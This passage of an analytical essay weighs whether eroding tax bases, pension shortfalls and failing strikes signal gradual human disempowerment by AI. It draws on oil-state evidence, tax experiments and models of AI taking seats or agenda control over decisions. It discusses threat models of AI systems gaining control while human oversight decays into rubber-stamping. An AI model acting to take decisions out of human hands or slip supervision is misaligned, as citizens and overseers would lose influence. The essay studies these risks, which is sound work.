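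Andersen and Ross make the stronger case about timing, but they accept that they can't prove government control of oil profits was the cause. The wave of new democracies after 1980 included much of Latin America and Eastern Europe, where the collapse of Soviet power mattered far more than tax systems did. They allow for democracy spreading within a region, but one wave is still weak evidence for a general law.

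Andersen and Ross also cite studies in which oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. For rich countries, this matters at least as much as the previous finding. Venezuela is probably an exception. It elected its governments for four decades while relying largely on oil, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

### What people do when the tax collector calls

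Cross-country data can't separate the effect of low taxes from the effects of bribes, subsidies or secret police. Experiments can isolate the effect of taxes, at least when testing the first half of the claim, that people who pay tax demand more from their government.

In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) studied a tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door to register owners and ask for property tax. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighborhoods they would visit. In the others, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did.

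The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. It also raised the share of people who attended a public meeting with officials or submitted an evaluation of the government from roughly 16 to 21 percent. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in travel costs and lost time. The increase in participation was still there an average of eight months after the collectors' visits.

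People who paid were no more likely to take part than people who didn't. Participation was correlated with being registered and not paying, as one would expect if people were withholding payment to get something in return. At the meetings, residents complained about erosion and asked why they should pay a government that did nothing about it. But some people who had already paid, and so had nothing left to withhold, also came. Weigel thinks the campaign may also have persuaded residents that the government was competent enough to be worth talking to.

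The experiment measured what citizens demanded, and it doesn't show that the government gave them any of it. The state had also never asked most of these people for tax before. ICTD, a tax research center, cautions that the result can't show how people respond to later tax increases or whether they get used to being asked. The result is even weaker evidence of what happens when a government stops taxing people who have paid for generations.

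Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, compared tax money with windfall revenue, such as oil income or grants from central government. The experiment involved 1,863 people in 93 villages in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. One group earned 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, and then paid 4,000 of it as a pretend tax to the district. The other group earned 10,000 and paid nothing. Both groups kept the same amount, but the first saw a district budget in which taxes made up 40 percent, while the second saw one in which windfalls made up 80 percent.

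Paying the tax raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by 5 percentage points. Everyone also received a postcard for telling the district government whether they were satisfied. To return it, they had to take it to a mailbox about ten minutes away. The taxed group was 6 points more likely to use the postcard to complain, but no more likely to return it overall or to say they would take part in politics. A later team reran the analysis and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*.

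Paler also gave some people in both groups real figures on how little of the budget went to services for citizens. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 points, and people who had paid no tax reacted as strongly as those who had. So people who pay no tax object to waste when they know about it, but they are less inclined to look for it.

A larger survey experiment found that citizens demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes. In *On Revenues and Accountability*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018) tested how representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans responded to money from taxes, oil and foreign aid, and asked more than 500 members of parliament similar questions. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests two reasons for the result.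 Value-added tax is included in prices, so people may not feel that they are paying it, and they may think of oil and aid money as theirs anyway.

The effect is clearest where an official came to the door, weaker where people made a token payment, and absent where researchers varied only the source of the money. Being asked in person to pay may matter more than where the government's money comes from. If so, withholding tax from wages weakened the effect for employees decades ago, and replacing income tax with a consumption tax would weaken it further.

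### Before the oil money came

Norway, Kuwait and Alaska all receive large sums from oil. The institutions each place already had greatly affected what its people could do about the money.

Norway was a democracy long before it found its first big oil field in 1969. It has had a constitution since 1814, governments that answer to parliament since 1884, and votes for women since 1913. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts the state's oil income into a fund, from which governments aim to spend about 3 percent a year. This spending covers only around a quarter of the budget, and high taxes on Norwegians cover most of the rest. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle oil money well, but not whether it could do without its people's taxes.

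Before Kuwait had oil, its ruling family lived partly on taxes from merchants, who could leave. Around 1910, some of the richest pearl merchants moved to Bahrain in protest at taxes, and the ruler had to make concessions to get them back. In 1938, leading families elected an assembly that tried to take control of the ruler's income, including payments from the oil company. The ruler dissolved it within months. Once oil exports began in 1946, the family no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that the merchants gave up most of their political claims in return for a share of the oil wealth.

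Kuwait's later history fits the theory less neatly. The country has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, often a noisy one, although its citizens pay no income tax. But emirs have been able to shut it, as they did in 1976, in 1986, and in May 2024, when it was suspended for up to four years. Parliament returned in 1992, after Iraq had invaded and the exiled rulers needed the support of Kuwaitis and of foreign governments. It seems to have returned because the rulers depended on citizens for something other than money.

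Alaska became a state in 1959, nine years before companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and its elections have remained free and competitive. After the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, to $1,022 a person, the state supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore it, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required, and residents had no state income tax to withhold in protest. Alaskans also live under a federal constitution and pay federal income tax, so their experience can't show what would happen in an independent country.

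Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That was close to the truth in Venezuela, where a 2021 university survey put about three quarters of people in extreme poverty after years of economic collapse. It is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Yearly output per person is more than $30,000 in Saudi Arabia and around $20,000 in Oman. Those averages don't show how evenly people share the money, and some Saudis are certainly poor. But roughly two fifths of the residents of each country are foreigners, many in badly paid jobs, so the typical citizen is probably better off than the typical resident.

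Saudis have schools, hospitals and subsidies but can't vote out their government. That is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment, so the correction changes what the comparison with AI supports.

### From oil revenue to AI revenue

The evidence on oil revenue comes mostly from autocracies that stayed autocratic. The United States and Europe would begin to rely on AI revenue with elections, courts and a free press already in place, as Norway did with oil. Judging by the record so far, that makes a loss of democracy much less likely. But the record is short, and few of the democracies in it stopped taxing wages.

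AI revenue would also come from companies that can bargain, because their owners can move profits or invest elsewhere, while an oil field stays where it is. A government that depended on taxing these owners would have to answer to them, unlike an oil monarch who controls the money himself. Ordinary people would not gain any influence over the government as a result.

Oil's effect on democracy also depended on who controlled the profits. Andersen and Ross found no harm to democracy while foreign companies kept much of the money, and clear harm only after governments took control of it. Public ownership of AI companies would be closer to those nationalizations than a tax would be. The government would no longer have to bargain with the companies' owners, and the effect on citizens would then depend on how well they could control the government.

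AI companies also differ from oil exporters in who their customers are. Kuwait sells its oil abroad and earns as much whether Kuwaitis are rich or poor. A government that taxes AI companies' domestic sales has a reason to want its people to have money to spend, as long as people are still the final buyers. That reason disappears if AI companies sell mainly abroad or to one another.

Oil states have never been able to do without people altogether. The Gulf monarchies have come closest, by hiring foreigners for most private-sector jobs and deporting those who cause trouble. They still employ many of their own citizens in government offices, partly to keep them content, and they rely on their own or their allies' soldiers. No oil state has been able to automate both its workforce and its army.

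## Whether the erosion is an early signal of disempowerment

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before an event people want warning of. Building permits are an example, because builders apply for them months before they hire anyone. When demand for homes weakens, permits fall first and construction jobs usually fall later. But permits also fall when a city's planning office is short of staff, so a drop in permits can be a false alarm.

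A good early signal of human disempowerment would have to meet four conditions:

1. It comes before the harm.
2. It shares a cause with the harm.
3. It seldom appears without the harm.
4. It leaves time to act.

Timing is especially important because even an accurate signal is useless if it appears after people have lost any realistic way to regain their influence.

### How much a sign should change the odds

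A sign that nearly always comes before disempowerment can still be almost worthless as a warning if it is also common where disempowerment doesn't follow. Suppose 100 countries adopt AI widely and 20 of them end up disempowering most of their citizens, so each country's chance is 20 percent before anyone looks for signs. Pension shortfalls appear in 80 percent of those 20 countries and in 60 percent of the other 80. Strikes stop working in 50 percent of the 20 and in 10 percent of the 80.

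| | Pension shortfall | Failed strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases with the sign | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Harmless cases with the sign | 48 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Chance of the harm if the sign appears | 16 of 64, or 25% | 10 of 18, or 56% |
| Chance of the harm if it doesn't | 4 of 36, or 11% | 10 of 82, or 12% |

A pension shortfall comes before most cases of disempowerment, but it raises the probability of disempowerment only from 20 to 25 percent. Failed strikes come before only half of them but are much stronger evidence when they occur.

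Adding more weak signs helps only a little. If income tax receipts also fell in 80 percent of bad cases and 60 percent of harmless ones, seeing both signs would raise the probability to 31 percent, but only if the two were independent. Both can fall because wages have fallen, so the second sign adds little to the first.

These percentages are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones because no country has yet experienced the harm. Oil states are the closest comparison, but they differ from today's democracies in too many ways for us to estimate the percentages from them.

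### Scoring the institutions

The scores below are therefore judgments. The harm is that most people lose their influence over the state and can't easily get it back.

| Sign | Before the harm? | Shared cause? | Rare without the harm? | Time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax receipts fall relative to GDP | Probably | Partly | No | Yes |
| Social insurance runs short of contributions | Probably | Partly | No | Yes |
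| Training levies bring in less | Probably | Partly | No | Yes |
| Union membership falls | Unclear | Weakly | No | Yes |
| Strikes fail because AI keeps output going | Probably | Strongly | Probably | Some |

The financial signs are rated "partly" for sharing a cause with disempowerment. AI would reduce these revenues by making firms need less human work, and the argument for disempowerment starts from that same reduced need. But a fall in revenue doesn't itself give anyone a reason to ignore voters.

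Union membership is a poor early signal of disempowerment, since it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI and can hold steady while an employer learns to operate without its staff.

Failed strikes are the best early signal of those considered here, if they fail because of AI and not because of a court order or poor organization. But by the time a strike fails this way, those workers have already lost their leverage over that employer. They may still have time to use their votes, and workers elsewhere may still have time to strike.

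### False alarms and missed alarms

These signs would have caused several false alarms about AI before it could do much office work. Ageing was already pushing up Germany's contribution rate, and American unions had already lost most of their private-sector members. Congress can also reduce receipts in a single vote, as it did in 2025. Even job adverts in occupations exposed to AI had begun to fall faster than others before ChatGPT's release, according to a study described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

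Autor and Kausik argue that wages can rise even as automation reduces labor's share of income, so a falling share does not necessarily mean falling pay. But they also warn of political dangers, including to the stability of democratic governments, if workers own little of the capital.

Missed alarms are more worrying because everything appears to be going well. In the benchmark scenario of Bastani and colleagues, AI raises output in the European Union by 12 percent. At the tax rates they use, revenue from taxes on labor, capital and consumption would grow by about 10 percent. Revenue would therefore fall as a share of the economy, but a minister who looked only at total receipts would see strong growth.

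Workers can lose leverage without losing jobs or pay. Suppose an insurer buys AI that could process most claims without its staff. It dismisses nobody, has a good year and pays everyone a 10 percent bonus. Income tax, pension contributions and training levies rise, and the union keeps its members. But a strike that would once have stopped 90 percent of claims would now stop 20 percent.

Britain's training levy can also rise as jobs disappear, because its threshold has stayed at a payroll of £3 million since 2017. If a firm at the threshold cuts 5 percent of its staff and raises everyone else's pay by 10 percent, its payroll grows to £3.135 million and its levy rises from zero to £675.

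### Signals that others are watching

Anthropic's policy framework ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, Anthropic recommends preparation, such as capital accounts and training grants. At about 10 percent, it adds longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used up their benefits or never found a first job, and rules that slow the pace at which firms displace workers. It would consider new taxes if unemployment rose above historical peaks, but it gives no number for those peaks, which could mean the US rate of nearly 15 percent in April 2020 or about 25 percent in 1933.

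Anthropic chose unemployment because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. But unemployment can also fall when people give up the search for work. If 5 people in a labor force of 100 are looking for a job and 3 of them stop, the rate drops from 5 to about 2 percent although nobody has found one. Anthropic therefore also wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, which would show some of what the unemployment rate leaves out.

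An unemployment rate of 10 percent could reflect either a temporary shock or a lasting fall in the demand for human work, and the two can require opposite policies. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could make a lasting fall worse by tying income more closely to employment. The watch list also doesn't measure whether people still have influence, though Anthropic designed it for job losses.

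Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring decisions more directly, by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For governments, they suggest tracking AI's part in making policy and the complexity of new laws, since people struggle to oversee laws they can't understand. One of the co-authors also collects warning signs in *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, including Albania's decision to appoint an AI system called Diella as a minister. Albania apparently hopes that Diella will gradually take on more public procurement and reduce corruption. Whether an official can still reject the contractor Diella picks matters more than its title.

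Measuring how much people use AI is not enough to tell whether they are being disempowered. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many measures don't distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all of her code may have more control over what she builds than before.

Newer indexes mostly measure the economy:

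- The Transformation Tracker, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), follows 12 series that should change if AI causes explosive growth. In July 2026, two of them gave strong evidence, four mild and six neutral.
- *The Iceberg Index* (2025) estimates how much of each occupation's wages pays for skills that AI systems have, based on a simulation of 151 million American workers. It measures what AI could do, and not whether employers have replaced anyone.
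- *The Agentic Economy* (2026) combines data on AI investment, business adoption, robots, energy use and jobs.

The Stanford tracker has the most explicit rule for calling something a signal. The researchers fit a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulate the values it might have taken had it stayed near its 2010 level. A recent value above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80 percent counts as mild. Six of the 12 series score at least mild, which looks like a lot, since chance alone would produce between two and three.

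However, the series overlap, and by design, the rule counts old trends as evidence if they continue. Capital's share of income scores "strong" because it has kept rising, as it did long before ChatGPT. Output and productivity growth, where an AI boom should be most obvious, still scores neutral.

The ADP payroll records on young workers may show job losses earlier. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the sample's workforce in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), so totals for all ages hide most of the decline in their employment.

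### Checking the policy myopia model

One recent paper does try to measure lost influence. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments will chase visible crises, hand more decisions to AI and lose the expertise they would need to take those decisions back. Sahoo proposes five signs of this:

- AI makes recommendations ever faster than officials can make decisions.
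- Experts who work on preventing problems leave their jobs sooner.
- Public bodies become less able to coordinate without AI.
- People challenge AI recommendations less often.
- Policy drifts toward goals that voters never endorsed.

The gap in speed between officials and AI systems would constantly give false alarms, because it widens whenever AI gets faster. If an official takes a day and an AI system takes a second, a new model that takes a tenth of a second makes the gap ten times wider, even though the official has lost nothing. How often people challenge AI recommendations is more informative, but a decline could also mean that the recommendations have improved.

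*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests telling the difference by sending overseers cases they ought to reject. Suppose an official approves 98 percent of an AI system's benefit decisions. If she catches 18 of 20 deliberate errors, she is checking the decisions, but if she catches only 2, she is rubber-stamping them. A reader of the post adds that this test misses officials who spot a mistake but keep quiet because they fear liability.

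Sahoo's model also predicts when the loss becomes irreversible, at 15 to 20 years in the baseline, but its numbers don't stand up:

- It cites a study for the claim that people lose 10 to 20 percent of complex skills each month without practice. The study is called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.
- It treats a loss of 10 to 15 percent a month in people's ability to correct AI as the same loss per year. Compounded, that monthly loss would be 72 to 86 percent a year.
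- It says US spending on prevention was $150 billion in 2007, or about 86 percent of federal spending. That implies a total of roughly $175 billion, when the government actually spent about $2.7 trillion.

Depending on the assumptions, the point of no return comes after 8 to 50 years. Sahoo counts it in the model's favor that every version has one, but the main equation guarantees something like it. The equation lets human capacity stay the same or shrink each year, but never grow. It assumes that people can't recover what they have lost, so it can't be used as evidence that the loss is permanent. The proposed signs don't depend on the equation, and some are still worth testing.

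### Why it matters who can refuse

A change in who can disrupt an institution by refusing to work is closer to the harm of disempowerment than a change in where government revenue comes from. If a legislature replaces income tax with a consumption tax, a nurses' strike is as disruptive as before. But if a hospital can run without its nurses, they have lost influence over it, whatever taxes they pay.

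Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that no widely accepted measure of such changes exists and propose a way to measure them. They study decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. They would track how these groups are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

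Suppose five officials allocate public housing by majority vote. Any three of them can decide, so there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of those groups is entirely human. If they take over three, the two remaining officials can't decide anything without an AI system's vote. The smallest winning group has three members in every case, so measuring its size alone wouldn't detect this loss of human control.

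AI could also gain power without holding a seat. If it draws up the shortlist of applicants, the officials keep all five votes but choose only from the names it gives them. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. In their model, the loss of agency ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so the measure applies to concentrated power in general.

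Strikers can usually block things but not decide them. A similar count would still work. At the example firm, stopping production might once have taken 20 of the 100 workers. After automation, it might take three engineers, and later only the AI supplier.

Payroll figures can miss people who could refuse to work. In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers authorized a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce but work for outside contractors, so the AI companies' staff numbers don't include them. Their leverage is hard to judge from the vote. Closing an office would inconvenience the staff, but customers could probably keep using the models.

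### Three things to measure

Statistical agencies could record how much output employers maintain during strikes. For an insurer, this would be the number of claims it processes in a strike week divided by the number in a normal week. If the figure rose from 30 percent in one strike to 85 percent in the next, the cost of a stoppage would fall by nearly four fifths, and in the bargaining model the extra pay the union could win would fall by the same proportion.

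The main weakness of strikes as a measure of workers' power is that unions avoid strikes they expect to lose, so the strikes that do happen would make workers look stronger than they are. Agencies could also ask employers how long they could run without particular groups of staff, though employers might exaggerate before pay talks. Moon and Boudreaux would also measure whether an organization could go back to human decision-making. A hospital could test this by scheduling its operations without AI for a day.

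Researchers could also compare where a government's revenue comes from with what it spends on people who bring it little money, such as schoolchildren and the long-term unemployed. Suppose taxes on wages fall from 50 to 30 percent of revenue. If spending per pupil then drops from 20 to 14 percent of GDP per person, the government may be responding to its new incentives. If the cuts came first, they need another explanation.

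Researchers should measure spending per pupil because the number of children is falling in many countries. They would also need to count school places and hospital treatments, because public services can shrink as a share of the economy without anyone getting less schooling or health care. When Bastani and colleagues hold public services fixed, the services' share of the economy falls by about 2 percentage points.

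Policy after job losses may be the most direct test of workers' political influence. Researchers could record what displaced workers asked for, whether politicians gave it to them and how long it took, then compare similar waves of job losses over time. The size of the benefits isn't enough to measure this influence. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare payments haven't stopped people who lost out to technology from turning to populist parties. That backlash may be unwelcome, but if it changes policy, votes still have influence. It would be more alarming if displaced workers kept electing people who promised to help them and policy didn't change.

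All these comparisons need a baseline, as *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues about the theory in general. If politicians met three in ten of displaced workers' demands before AI and still meet three in ten afterwards, they have not become less responsive to those workers.

### An ordinary fiscal problem

Most of the erosion so far has familiar causes, and governments have dealt with worse. People don't generally take Germany's rising contribution rate as a sign that its voters are losing influence. AI's share of the problem also looks manageable. In Bastani and colleagues' benchmark, the deficit rises by 0.87 percent of value added. Raising tax rates on labor, capital and consumption by about a fiftieth would cover the increase if people didn't change their behavior. The labor tax rate, for example, would go from 37 to 37.7 percent.

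Treating a shortage of money as a loss of power could also lead to bad policy. A government that wanted to stay dependent on workers might refuse to fund pensions and health care from general taxes. People without jobs would then lose their benefits for the sake of influence they no longer had.

Even if the erosion is a reliable signal, it might show only that power is passing to a few people, not that humanity as a whole is losing it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson considers the first outcome more likely.

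The fiscal explanation is convincing for each revenue shortfall on its own, but it would be less convincing if several institutions weakened together. Ageing makes pensions more expensive, but it also makes workers scarcer, which should strengthen unions, and it gives employers no new way to withstand a strike. It would therefore be much harder to blame ageing if pension shortfalls coincided with falling levy receipts and failing strikes. That had not happened by December 2026. Britain's levy was bringing in more money, and American unions represented more workers than a year earlier.

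### Acting on a weak signal

The case for acting now depends more on timing than on the strength of the evidence. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI while those governments still have an incentive to serve citizens, and Moon and Boudreaux warn that disempowerment could happen without any single step looking catastrophic. If people wait for an unmistakable sign, they may no longer be able to respond when it comes.

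Whether the pension shortfall justifies a policy depends on what the policy costs. Suppose the harm would cost a country 10, early precautions would prevent it entirely, and the shortfall raises the estimated chance of harm from 20 to 25 percent. The most the country should spend on precautions then rises from 2 to 2.5. If they cost 1, they were already worth taking at 20 percent, so the shortfall doesn't change the decision. Cheap steps, such as better statistics or small capital accounts, don't need a warning sign to justify them.

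Drastic steps require stronger evidence. If the precautions cost 4, a pension shortfall isn't enough to justify them. Failed strikes would be enough, since they imply a 56 percent chance of disempowerment, which makes the precautions worth 5.6. But if by then it is too late to prevent more than half of the harm, the precautions are worth at most 2.8, and the country is never justified in taking them. An equally informative measurement that came sooner would solve this problem. The best candidate is probably the share of output that employers could maintain without their staff, if agencies can measure it before anyone has to strike.
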